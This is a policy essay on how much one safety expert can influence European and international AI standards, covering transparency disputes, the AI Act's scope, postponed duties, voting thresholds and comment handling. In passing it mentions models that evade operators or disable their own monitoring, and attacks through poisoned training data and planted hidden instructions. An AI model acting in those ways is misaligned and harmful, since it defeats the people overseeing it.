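Corporate Europe Observatory took its findings to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It asked for the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents to be published, for consultants to name their clients, and for a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which asked the Commission how it ensures that the standards organisations work in an open and inclusive way.

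The European Commission answered in February 2026 that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so minutes and experts' contributions fall outside a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. In that ruling, the court found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission added that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anyone who wants to see them can apply to join through a national body, as the Commission had told the Observatory a year earlier.

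The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with the Commission's reply. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she welcomed its detail but pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked what legal means the Commission has to require more openness from the standards organisations. She announced her request for more openness on 27 November 2026. The Commission is not legally bound to do what an Ombudsman asks.

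Publishing participants' affiliations would help a lone safety expert somewhat. She could point out that several of her opponents share an employer, and the convenor could take that into account when judging consensus. Publishing minutes would also let researchers check claims about influence that now rest on anonymous interviews, but neither measure would give her more colleagues or more time.

Legislation may bring a larger change. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which works on open technology policy. The proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to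 slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. It would also add transparency and accountability requirements. National bodies would have to lower participation fees for small and medium-sized firms, as Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports. Small safety non-profits would benefit from lower fees only if the final law or the national body extended them to such groups.

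Other parts of the proposal could make a newcomer's position harder. The Commission wants to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, partly through binding deadlines. A shorter process takes fewer years of an expert's time, but if she again needs nine months to get the documents, she will miss a larger share of the drafting. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice* explains that the proposal would also let companies use interim results to support their claims of conformity while the full standard is still under development. Early wording would then matter sooner, which favours experts who arrive with text already drafted.

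The Commission also wants to make wider use of specifications from outside the European system and to let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. A safety group with a well-developed test might find it easier to contribute this way than through a seat on JTC 21, but so might an industry consortium with a larger staff. The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal and may change it, so an expert who joins JTC 21 now will work under the existing rules.

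## The view that the standards reach too little of the risk

A safety-minded expert could get her clause into a standard and still prevent very little harm. The standard might cover hiring software when she is worried about general-purpose models. It might take effect after companies have replaced the systems its drafters had in mind. Or a company might comply with the clause and release a dangerous system anyway.

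These objections leave the chance of getting "shall" into the clause untouched and lower *v*, the value of having it there. Let *V* be the value of an effective test for severe failures if every AI system that needed one had to pass it from today. Suppose the standard covers a share *s* of the danger and applies for a share *t* of the time in which the danger exists. Suppose also that the tests companies run under it are only a fraction *c* as effective as they should be. Then

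*v* = *s* × *t* × *c* × *V*.

With invented shares of 20%, 50% and 30%, *v* is 3% of *V*. An expert who adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a binding clause, as in the earlier example, would contribute 0.45% of *V* on average. That could justify two years of work if *V* is very large. A critic therefore has to show that the shares are tiny, or that the expert would achieve more elsewhere.

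### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards for high-risk AI systems in ten areas: risk management, the quality of datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* links conformity with these standards to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, while EN 18286 deals with Article 17.

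Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. For uses like these, the classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. A chatbot intended for none of the listed uses is not high-risk under this rule, however capable it is.

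The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 10* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines define these as models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks", have extra duties to address large-scale harm. According to the Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the harms they must consider include loss of control, cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. A safety-minded expert would probably put these harms first, but none of the ten requested areas covers the duties that address them.

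As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service has since updated. The Commission instead points developers to a Code of Practice. Following this voluntary code helps a company comply with its duties, but does not bring the presumption of conformity that following a cited standard does.

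The Act would also allow a harmonised standard for general-purpose models to bring that presumption. But CEN and CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026), a set of training slides, explains that the Commission must request a standard before citing it. An expert therefore cannot close the gap by persuading JTC 21 to write about frontier models on its own initiative. The committee could publish such a text, but it would lack the legal effect that makes European standards attractive to her.

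The gap is narrower than the legal categories suggest, because companies build high-risk systems on general-purpose models. Under the draft guidelines, several AI systems that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, even if they are agents coordinating a chain of actions. When AI forms part of a regulated product, its classification also depends on more than the provider's stated purpose. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. This software can count as a safety component because its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

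The share *s* is therefore above zero and will probably grow as companies use general-purpose models in hospitals, power grids and recruitment. But a test under the high-risk rules would examine how the model performs the task it is used for, so a model that sorts job applications reliably could pass and still help someone plan a cyberattack.

### Who is writing standards for frontier models

Formal standards bodies have begun work on general-purpose and frontier models, though most of it is at an early stage. INCITS is developing an American framework for frontier risks (project 594202x), which is the closest match to a safety-minded expert's concerns. ANSI published the call for participants on 16 June 2026 and mentioned no draft. The framework is meant to cover the whole risk management cycle, so someone who joined early could still influence its structure.

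The most relevant SC 42 project is ISO/IEC 42119-8, the document on benchmarking and red-teaming that James Gealy of SaferAI edits. Singapore proposed it, and SC 42 considered it at a meeting there in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark*. It is meant to make test results reproducible and comparable between organisations. That would help a regulator check a developer's claims, but a common method does not by itself require anyone to stop a release after a bad result.

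In 央视新闻's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, the country's market regulator says that China is leading a proposed international guide on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the deliberate poisoning of models. The regulator also says that China has 155 expert registrations in SC 42 and takes part in all its working groups. An independent expert who wants to influence the guide would join a committee where one country has that many registrations.

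Another proposal, ISO/IEC NP 26200, concerns the evaluation and governance of large language models. Voting on whether to start work on it closed on 9 December 2025, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute. Its scope excludes proprietary models, so it would not cover the systems that many leading developers sell. A strong clause on severe failures would therefore apply to few of the models most likely to need it.

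ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has already published EN 304 223, a standard that covers generative AI and sets 13 principles and requirements for securing AI models and systems from design to end of life. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026), it deals with threats such as poisoned training data and hidden instructions that attackers plant in material a model reads. It does not address the risk that a model evades its own operators. The Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI Act standards, so a company that follows EN 304 223 probably gains no presumption of conformity with the Act.

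Government guidance and industry rules may fill some of the gap before any of these projects finishes. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted practices for benchmarking language models and took comments until 31 March 2026 (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*). In September 2026, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described the three laboratories' plans for a self-regulatory body that would set safety standards. They reportedly want to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and model it on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

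If the laboratories go ahead, their own body might set the working rules for frontier models while INCITS is still drafting. The laboratories' body could move quickly because it would not need agreement from dozens of countries. An outside expert might have no right to join it.

### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. It updated the request in June 2025. The Council of the EU gives the new deadline as August 2026, while the European Parliament's briefing gives August 2025. The later date is more plausible because the Council's timeline put the first mature drafts no earlier than the last quarter of 2025.

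By October 2026 the Commission had cited only EN 18286, and CEN and CENELEC were still developing the rest. That citation came nearly three and a half years after the first request.

The EU responded by postponing the duties through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

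A system already in service before the relevant new date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, according to Mondaq. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore keep using it without meeting the new requirements. It is unclear whether public authorities get the same treatment. If an expert gets her clause into a standard in 2026, some of the systems she had in mind may never have to satisfy it.

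If it takes the current average of six years, a European standard begun in January 2027 would appear in early 2033. International projects can be faster. ISO (2026) lists new projects, including one on utility tunnels, on a track labelled "SDT 36", which apparently means 36 months.

The history of the AI Act gives a rough measure of how much AI can change in that time. The Commission proposed the law in 2021. Before its publication in July 2024, the Council and the Parliament had added a chapter on general-purpose models, the category that includes OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. In about three years, half the average time for a European standard, the proposal's categories no longer fit the technology. This measures how lawmakers reacted rather than how fast the systems improved, but it is the kind of change that matters to someone drafting a clause.

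The standards are narrow partly because of the same history. The Commission's 2023 request followed the technical areas in its own proposal, before lawmakers had settled the chapter on general-purpose models, and the updated 2025 request continued that work. A safety expert who joined in 2023 to improve the requested drafts would have been working from a list written for an earlier version of the law.

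### How a compliant company can still cause harm

Sebastian Hallensleben, the JTC 21 chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies specify a process more often than a result. He found this unsatisfactory because "it tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". An inspector can check whether a company held a review or wrote a report, but neither shows how often its system fails.

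Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties gave the example of a standard that could require a company to take a certain number of steps to detect bias in its dataset and correct it. The company can "tick all the boxes" and comply with the law while the harm remains, because the steps might miss one form of bias or the correction might not work for the people who later use the system.

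The invented clause has the same weakness. Suppose a provider runs 100 independent tests for severe failures, finds none and files a report. That satisfies "shall test", but a system that fails 3% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 100 tests. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with similar confidence would take about 30,000 tests, and the clause does not say how many to run.

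A requirement on the outcome would set a maximum failure rate and a method for measuring it. A system that exceeded the limit could not conform, even with complete documentation. Drafters have reasons besides industry pressure to avoid such limits. Someone has to decide how many failures are acceptable, and the same limit may not suit an exam grader and a surgical robot. The NIST draft also warns that automated benchmarks work best on structured tasks that stay stable over time. Searching for new ways a frontier model might evade oversight is not that kind of task, so a fixed test could miss important failures.

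Industry preferences probably matter as well. According to Hallensleben, many stakeholders prefer standards that describe best practice to ones with enforceable requirements. But the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* says the harmonised standards should include detailed technical specifications. An expert who wants a standard to specify the number of tests, a method and a pass mark can therefore cite the request, and this may help more than a general appeal to safety.

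Moving to the Code of Practice would not solve the problem. Its Commitment 8 requires providers of models with systemic risk to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each risk. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). These duties could prevent an accident caused by everyone assuming a colleague was responsible, but they do not set a level of danger at which a company must stop.

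Little evidence exists on how much process duties reduce harm from AI. NIST has published a report that sketches a possible way to evaluate whether AI standards meet their goals, such as reducing harm and promoting trust. Until someone carries out such evaluations, both supporters and critics are mostly guessing at *c*.

### Later standards, extra time and written records

Supporters of joining can answer that later standards build on early text, so a clause written for hiring software may end up governing frontier models. JTC 21 has borrowed from international texts, which supports this argument, but its decision not to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act is a clear counterexample.

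Reuse looks less likely for frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) that frontier developers' testing differs significantly from testing for narrower AI. Frontier testing often involves more sophisticated work on how someone might misuse a model or how a disaster might unfold. The Forum is not neutral, because its members would benefit from a standard that matched their existing procedures. But the technical point is plausible, and the INCITS project is also designing a specialised framework rather than extending a general one.

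Early text in the INCITS framework has a better chance of spreading to other standards bodies. The INCITS committee is the US mirror committee for SC 42, so it could later propose the framework as an international project. JTC 21 could then adopt that text if the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models. None of these steps has happened yet.

A different reply is that the postponement gives drafters time to improve weak texts. They do have time, because most of the requested standards were unfinished in October 2026 and the duties for stand-alone uses start more than a year later. But it is doubtful that they will use it for safety. CEN and CENELEC adopted measures in October 2025 to speed up the work, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. That timetable would give companies a year to prepare and leave drafters little of the extra time to reopen arguments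 about content.

The legal scholar Raposo also doubts that the delay fixed much, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that it mainly gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she would not necessarily welcome stricter standards. A safety expert can accept her judgement of the delay and still hope to use the extra time, provided the expert joins the working group before the draft goes to enquiry.

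The reply about records has the firmest legal basis. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, so their documents may be an authority's best evidence of what they knew before a release. If a hiring tool rejects every applicant with a certain disability, an inspector could ask for the test report. A report showing that the company saw the problem would support enforcement, and a missing test would be an easily proven breach. If the clause said "should" instead of "shall", the company might have no report to hand over.

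For general-purpose models, the Act itself requires providers to keep certain documents and give them to the authorities. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with support from a panel of 60 independent experts. This is good evidence that the records must exist and that competent people can read them. There is still no evidence that inspection has prevented a severe accident, and the Act's own duties for high-risk systems cannot provide any before December 2027.

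### When "shall" would bind a frontier developer

Suppose the working group accepts the expert's comment, the Commission cites the standard, and the clause reads "The provider shall test the AI system for severe failures before release." Whether the clause binds a frontier model developer depends on what it sells and how it chooses to comply.

A company that launches its own tool for sorting job applications in the EU in 2028 is the provider of a high-risk system. If it relies on the standard to show compliance, it must run the standard's test, but it could show compliance another way. Even if it runs the test, it only has to test the recruitment tool, not every capability of the model inside it.

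If a recruitment firm builds the tool on a developer's model and sells it under its own name, the firm will normally have to run the test. The firm may demand test results from the developer in the contract, so that the clause affects the developer indirectly, but a small customer may have little power to insist. An ISO proposal form on the risks of generative AI states that giving responsibility to someone who cannot control a risk can waste a great deal of effort. The recruitment firm can measure how the tool treats applicants, but it may be unable to find or repair a fault deep in the model.

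If the developer releases the same model as a general assistant, with no listed high-risk purpose, the clause does not bind the developer. The developer still has the Act's duties for general-purpose models, including the extra ones if the model may pose systemic risks, and may follow the Code of Practice. It could apply the standard voluntarily, but an inspector could not treat a skipped test as a breach of the high-risk rules. The clause also would not cover harm that a model causes during training or internal use, because it requires a test only before release.

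This could change if the Commission requested standards on general-purpose models, JTC 21 wrote the same duty into one of them, and the Commission cited that standard. Outside the EU, a government or customer could make the INCITS framework binding by writing it into a law or contract. The expert would then need to get "shall" into that framework too, along with a test for the failures frontier models are likely to have.

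## How often a single vote decides the outcome

Once a working group has settled the wording, countries vote on the whole draft. A delegate who failed to get "shall" into the clause on severe failures can still ask her mirror committee to vote against the draft if she thinks it too weak. If she succeeded, her country's yes vote may help the draft pass despite opposition from countries that dislike the cost. Either way, her country's vote changes the result only if the other votes leave the draft right at the approval threshold.

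### The international rules

SC 42's drafts now fall under the 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives. ISO (2026) told its committees in May that this edition would take effect on 5 October and replace the separate supplement for JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. To pass under the Directives, a draft International Standard needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members, the countries that have committed to work on the committee's projects. Also, no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those of other national bodies, may be negative.

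Neither count includes abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments, so a country cannot block a draft without giving technical reasons. The same two tests apply to the final draft.

If only participating members vote, the quarter rule is stricter than the two-thirds rule. A draft with 70% of the votes in favour and 30% against meets the two-thirds rule but still fails. A Technical Specification, a less formal kind of document, needs only the two-thirds majority. SC 42's text on benchmarking and red-teaming is a Technical Specification, so it is harder to block.

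### The chance that one vote is decisive

A country's vote is decisive if voting the other way would have changed the result. The Banzhaf index is the share of possible voting patterns in which a country's vote is decisive.

For example, if 30 participating members vote and nobody abstains, the draft passes with seven noes and fails with eight, because a quarter of 30 is 7.5. One country's vote is therefore decisive when exactly seven of the other 29 vote no. Those 29 countries can vote in about 537 million (2²⁹) ways, and 1,560,780 of these include exactly seven noes. The country's Banzhaf index, the share of these voting patterns in which its vote is decisive, is 0.29%, or about 1 in 344.

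The index treats every pattern as equally likely, as if each country tossed a coin. But a committee normally sends a draft out only after its chair has found a consensus, so noes should be much rarer than that. Let *r* be the probability that each of the other countries votes no, independently of the rest. The chance of exactly seven noes is then

1,560,780 × *r*⁷ × (1 − *r*)²².

If *r* is 10%, this comes to 0.156 × 0.0985, or about 1.5%. The delegate still has to change her own country's position. If we also assume she has a 5% chance of doing so, her chance of deciding the ballot is 1.5% × 5%, or about 0.08%.

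| Chance that each other country votes no | Chance that one vote is decisive | Chance that one person decides the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04% | 0.002%, or 1 in 51,000 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| 25% | 17% | 0.85%, or 1 in 120 |

The last row is close to the best case for her, because at 25% the other countries cast just over seven noes on average. In the middle row, someone who took part in five ballots a year would decide one about every 260 years on average.

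Abstentions by other countries help her somewhat. If ten of the 30 countries abstain, six noes are enough to defeat the draft, and at *r* = 10% the chance that one vote is decisive rises from 1.5% to 2.7%. For a Technical Specification with 30 votes, the chance is only 0.03%, because exactly ten of the other 29 countries would have to vote no.

Even a decisive no vote rarely ends a project. After a failed enquiry vote, the committee can circulate a revised draft for another eight-week ballot, return to an earlier stage, turn the text into a Technical Specification or cancel the work. The most likely result is a delay and another round of drafting. Whether that reduces harm depends on what companies do in the meantime, since a weak standard may be better than none. This is a reason to count a decisive vote for less than the full value of a binding clause (*v*).

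### Country weights in Europe

A draft from JTC 21 follows the voting rules of whichever parent organisation leads the project. The cover of CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, shows that it went to CEN's members for enquiry, so CEN's rules apply.

The *CEN-CENELEC Internal Regulations* (2026) require a CEN draft to win 55% of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65% of the combined population of the countries that voted. CENELEC instead requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of a fixed set of weights, in which Germany has 29 and Luxembourg 4. Under CEN's population test, Germany counts for more than 120 times as much as Luxembourg.

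Neither organisation counts abstentions. A country that votes no must give reasons, as at ISO and IEC, but the European voting rules do not provide for discarding a no vote without them.

Votes on standards requested by the Commission are counted twice, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 from the European Economic Area (EEA), here the EU countries, Norway and Iceland. This arrangement follows from a 2022 EU regulation, according to CEN's *Voting policy*. If the EEA count is positive, the draft passes even if the full count is negative. If only the full count is positive, the Technical Board, which supervises the committees, discusses the draft. If the Board finds no consensus, its EEA members decide by a weighted vote.

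British experts can help write AI Act standards, but the United Kingdom cannot vote down a text that the EEA members have approved. A safety-minded expert who can choose between national standards bodies has a reason to prefer one inside the EEA if she expects the vote to matter.

The 29 countries in an EEA count have about 456 million people, by CEN's figures. If all of them vote, the countries voting no must have more than 35% of that population, or roughly 160 million people, to defeat a draft. Germany and France together have 152 million, so they cannot block a draft alone. If both oppose it, a no from any one of twelve other countries, from Italy down to Austria in population, is enough to defeat it, but a no from Bulgaria, Ireland or Luxembourg is not.

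Small countries could also block a draft by number, but that would take 14 noes, and the 14 smallest members have only 9% of the EEA population. With 29 countries voting and *r* at 10%, the chance that a single vote tips the 55% test is less than one in a million, so in practice a small country's vote is decisive only if the population count is extremely close. A delegate may find it easier to persuade Luxembourg's mirror committee than Germany's, but she would gain much less by doing so.

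The weights also make abstentions more powerful. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a 2017 guide to voting practice, tells members to abstain when they cannot reach a national consensus. A delegate who splits her mirror committee but fails to win it over may therefore turn a yes into an abstention. In the international example with 30 votes, that switch never defeats a draft, because seven noes out of 29 are still less than a quarter. In the European count, however, Poland can defeat a draft by abstaining if Germany and France vote no and everyone else votes yes, because the countries in favour then have only about 64% of the population counted.

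### Votes that move together

The calculations for 30 countries assume that each country decides independently. This is unlikely when the same firms sit in several delegations.

Suppose that each country normally has a 5% chance of voting no, but that in one ballot in ten a coordinated campaign raises this to 25%. The average chance is 7%. If countries voted independently with a 7% chance of voting no in every ballot, one vote would be decisive in 0.26% of ballots. With the campaigns, one vote is decisive in 1.7% of ballots, more than six times as many, and nearly all of these are ballots with a campaign. A delegate who can recognise those ballots in advance should save her effort for them.

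A bloc can also make her country's vote irrelevant. If seven national bodies oppose a draft together and each of the other 22 has a 5% chance of voting no, her country's vote decides the outcome 32% of the time. If the bloc has eight members, the draft fails however her country votes. Coordination can therefore raise or lower the value of one vote, depending on the size of the bloc, which outsiders usually cannot see.

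The European rules probably favour people with their own contacts. While a draft is out for a vote, CEN and CENELEC prohibit formally discussing it at official meetings or circulating positions on it through their official IT tools. Private calls are still possible, but they are easier for a multinational with colleagues in ten countries than for a lone safety expert, who has to know whom to call.

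Like a company, the consultant who reviews draft harmonised standards could influence many countries' votes at once. Under the 2017 guide, a negative assessment from the consultant is an accepted reason to vote no, because the Commission might refuse to cite the text. An expert who persuaded the consultant that a vague test was inadequate might therefore affect far more votes than her own country's.

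### Results of AI ballots

Vote counts for AI standards are hard to find. CEN-CENELEC announced the approval of EN 18286, the quality management standard, without giving the votes for and against. iTeh Standards lists the closing date of the formal vote but no tally.

The enquiry on EN 18286 may not have gone entirely smoothly. A week before it opened, CEN and CENELEC had said that AI drafts with a positive enquiry result could skip the formal vote, yet EN 18286 still had one. Perhaps the enquiry vote failed, or perhaps it passed and JTC 21 still wanted to make technical changes before publication. Only a failed vote would suggest a close or hostile ballot.

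ISO resolutions from October 2024 record that SC 42 supported a nine-month extension for a standard on classifying AI systems, with only the United Kingdom objecting. The objection did not stop the committee, but the decision concerned a timetable, so it is weak evidence about votes on contested requirements.

CEN approved a revised standard for electronic invoices in 2026. VATupdate's *CEN Approves EN 16931-1:2026, Updating the European eInvoicing Standard for ViDA* (2026) reports that the standards bodies of 17 EU countries voted in favour and the rest abstained. No single country came close to deciding the vote. But an invoice format may attract less opposition than a costly safety test, so this vote is weak evidence about AI standards.

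Without published tallies, nobody outside the committees can tell whether AI drafts belong in the 5% row or the 25% row of the table, and the estimates in those rows differ by a factor of more than 400. Publishing the tallies would help, but measuring how often drafts pass or fail by one vote would take many ballots.

### What a negative vote can obtain

A country's vote can influence a text even when it doesn't decide the ballot. The ISO/IEC Directives require committees to respond to every comment and state that "every attempt shall be made to resolve negative votes". After an enquiry, the easiest way to resolve a negative vote is often to change the sentence the country objected to.

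In the invented example, the delegate would first persuade her mirror committee that a standard with an optional test for severe failures is unacceptable. Her country would then vote no at the enquiry and submit a technical comment asking for "shall", which would make the test mandatory. If the working group accepts the comment, the country has no reason to vote no again. The group would gain a supporter by making the change, even if the original draft would have passed comfortably without her country's support.

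The delegate cannot offer her country's yes vote in exchange for changes to the text, because ISO/IEC and European rules both forbid conditional yes votes. CEN advises a country with technical comments on an enquiry draft to vote yes only if it could accept the text even if those comments were not adopted. Her mirror committee therefore has to decide whether one verb justifies voting against the whole standard. Many of its members may agree with her about the verb and still want the standard published.

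CEN expects a country that voted yes at the enquiry to approve the final text, unless the draft has changed substantially or the consultant's assessment is negative. A country that voted no may do so again if the committee rejected its comments. The countries that can threaten to vote against the final text are therefore mainly those that objected at the enquiry. If a country breaks these expectations and its vote defeats the draft, the committee's secretary contacts it to discuss its position, and the standard passes if the country changes its mind.

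By the final ballot, it is too late to trade a vote for a better clause. ISO and IEC allow no technical changes to an approved final draft and keep the comments for the next review. CEN and CENELEC permit only limited technical changes in exceptional cases, to prevent a deficient standard. A draft that skips the formal vote has no final ballot, so the enquiry may be the last chance to vote against it.

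How much a delegate can gain by voting no probably depends on the margin. A committee facing seven noes out of 30 has a strong reason to win over one of the objectors, while a committee facing a single no can publish anyway. The Directives are explicit that sustained opposition during drafting gives nobody a veto. The working group also has to consider whether a concession would lose other votes. Changing "should" to "shall" is less attractive if it wins back one country but loses two.

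If at least two participating members object within eight weeks to the chair's decision on how to proceed after an enquiry, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting. Defeating a draft in the 30-country example takes eight no votes, so finding one ally abroad may be a better use of the delegate's time than trying to assemble a blocking minority. The meeting would give her a hearing but would not guarantee that her view prevails.

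A rough comparison suggests that this indirect influence is the larger part of a vote's value. If she has the assumed 5% chance of changing her country's position, and a formal no vote raises the chance of the group accepting her comment by 20 percentage points, she adds one percentage point to the chance of getting the clause. That is about 13 times her chance of deciding the ballot when other countries vote no 10% of the time. The 20-point figure is invented, and no published record shows how often AI committees have changed a text to win back a vote. But the indirect influence would still be larger if the true figure were only 2 points.

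## How much text one participant changes through comments

A delegate can ask for changes without voting against a draft. Working group members can comment on drafts throughout the work, and a country that votes yes at the enquiry stage can still attach a list of corrections. The group has limited time and hundreds of requests to consider, so how much one person changes depends a good deal on how the group handles them.

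### The invented comment, step by step

Suppose the sentence with "should" is in clause 7.3 of an enquiry draft. The expert fills in one row of a comment table, which usually asks for the clause, the type of comment (general, technical or editorial), the reason and the proposed wording. She marks her comment as technical because changing the verb changes what a company must do. She explains that a provider could skip the test and still conform, then writes out the whole sentence with "shall". If she wrote only that the clause was too weak, the editor would have to work out new wording, and a busy editor might reject the comment instead.

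Her mirror committee reviews the comment next. According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides on JTC 21's work, national bodies are supposed to make sure that comments are of high quality and reflect a national consensus. The committee can forward her comment unchanged, merge it with a colleague's, soften it or drop it. If two members worry about small firms, the committee may change the wording to "shall, where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the provider. The European comment table would not show that she had lost the argument in her national committee.

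Some participants can comment without going through the mirror committee. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, counted 17 partner and liaison organisations that could comment directly on the draft of EN 18286, including ETUC, ANEC and the equality network Equinet. The four societal stakeholder organisations can comment at the enquiry and again during the formal vote, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026). Members of the public can comment at the enquiry without joining their national body, although ETUC warns that some countries close their consultations before the European deadline. They also have to find the draft, and one reader of Smith's post asked where people outside the process could see it.

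The committee's staff then combine all the tables in clause order, and the editor normally proposes whether to accept each comment, accept it with changes, or reject it. These proposals matter because the group has little time. ETUC reported that in late 2025 JTC 21's Working Group 2 was going through more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on its risk management draft, apparently requests to reopen points the group had already decided. At five minutes each, 400 requests would take 33 hours, or about 17 two-hour meetings.

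That November, JTC 21's leaders presented a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. A group working to such limits will probably adopt most of the editor's proposals as a block and debate only the comments somebody asks to discuss. The expert therefore has to persuade the editor beforehand or attend the meeting and ask to discuss her comment.

Suppose she is there when the convenor reaches clause 7.3. Eva Marečková, an AI consultant who joined JTC 21's Working Group 4 in 2026, describes such meetings as people going through a document line by line, asking whether a definition holds and whether a requirement is testable. The invented clause is open to both objections because it doesn't define "severe failure". An engineer could object to that while accepting "shall". The group might settle on "The provider shall test the AI system for the severe failures identified in its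 risk assessment."

The editor records the comment as accepted with changes. The expert got the verb she wanted, but the provider now chooses the failures. This is at best a partial success, though anyone counting accepted comments would count it as a full one.

She could have done better by sending a second comment that defined "severe failure". A definition applies wherever the draft uses the term, so it can change more than any single verb. If the term means only death or injury, it excludes a system that disables its own monitoring without hurting anyone. Adding the loss of an operator's ability to stop or correct the system would extend every clause about severe failures to cover that loss.

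### Consensus when somebody keeps objecting

If the group rejects her comment and she keeps objecting, she usually can't block the draft under consensus, as she could if approval had to be unanimous. International standards bodies define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition, on substantial issues, from any important part of the interests concerned, and they state that it need not imply unanimity.

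The convenor therefore has to decide whether the delegate speaks for an "important part" of those interests. If the convenor decides she does, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve her objection. Otherwise, the ISO/IEC Directives allow the group to record it and move on. An objection shared by a consumer expert and a trade unionist is harder to dismiss than one from a single researcher at a small non-profit, even if the researcher's argument is better.

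This gives the convenor considerable discretion, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that company employees often held the position in SC 42. The convenors included people from Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. A Huawei vice president chaired the committee. These affiliations don't show that any of them misjudged a consensus. But in the expert's case, one persistent person with no large organisation behind her asks for something costly, and a convenor could reasonably decide either that there is consensus or that there isn't.

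After a rejection, the delegate can request reconsideration if the group allows it, look for allies, or ask her mirror committee to raise the point again at the enquiry. She can also mention it to the Commission officials who observe the work, since they can say that a vague clause may prevent citation.

The Commission's objections carry far more weight than ordinary comments. When it reviewed a working draft of the cybersecurity standard in late 2025, it listed the improvements needed before the text could give a presumption of conformity. According to ETUC, the drafting team responded with a comprehensive rewrite, which it hoped to finish before Christmas. The Commission also said it would assess every requested standard before its enquiry. An expert who can show the officials in time that her point is relevant to that assessment might change more text than she could with fifty comments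 of her own, though they would then share the credit.

Groups sometimes reach unanimity. ETUC reported that Working Group 2 agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, though some members may have given up on points they had lost.

### How few people write

The officer told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write it. Because the officer was active in a national committee, these figures could describe either all European AI standards or one country's share of the work. A newcomer would be joining a handful of authors if they cover all of Europe, but the total could be much larger if they cover one country. Participants from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, and five writers from each country would make 110.

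The national reading seems more likely, since five people could hardly write all the documents for JTC 21's five working groups and dozens of projects. Under either reading, a single document has few authors, because even 110 people spread over the 35 standards that JTC 21 had under development in July 2026 would be about three per standard, if nobody worked on more than one. The estimate is one anonymous person's impression and does not include shares of text, so it cannot establish how much each author writes.

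Other reports suggest that usable text is scarcer than people. JTC 21 had over 200 registered experts, but many were new to drafting, according to the Council's slides. Commission officials told the Copenhagen plenary that the delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise, and the group writing the datasets standard was still appealing for contributions that December. An expert who can turn a safety concern into a testable requirement has a skill the committee lacks.

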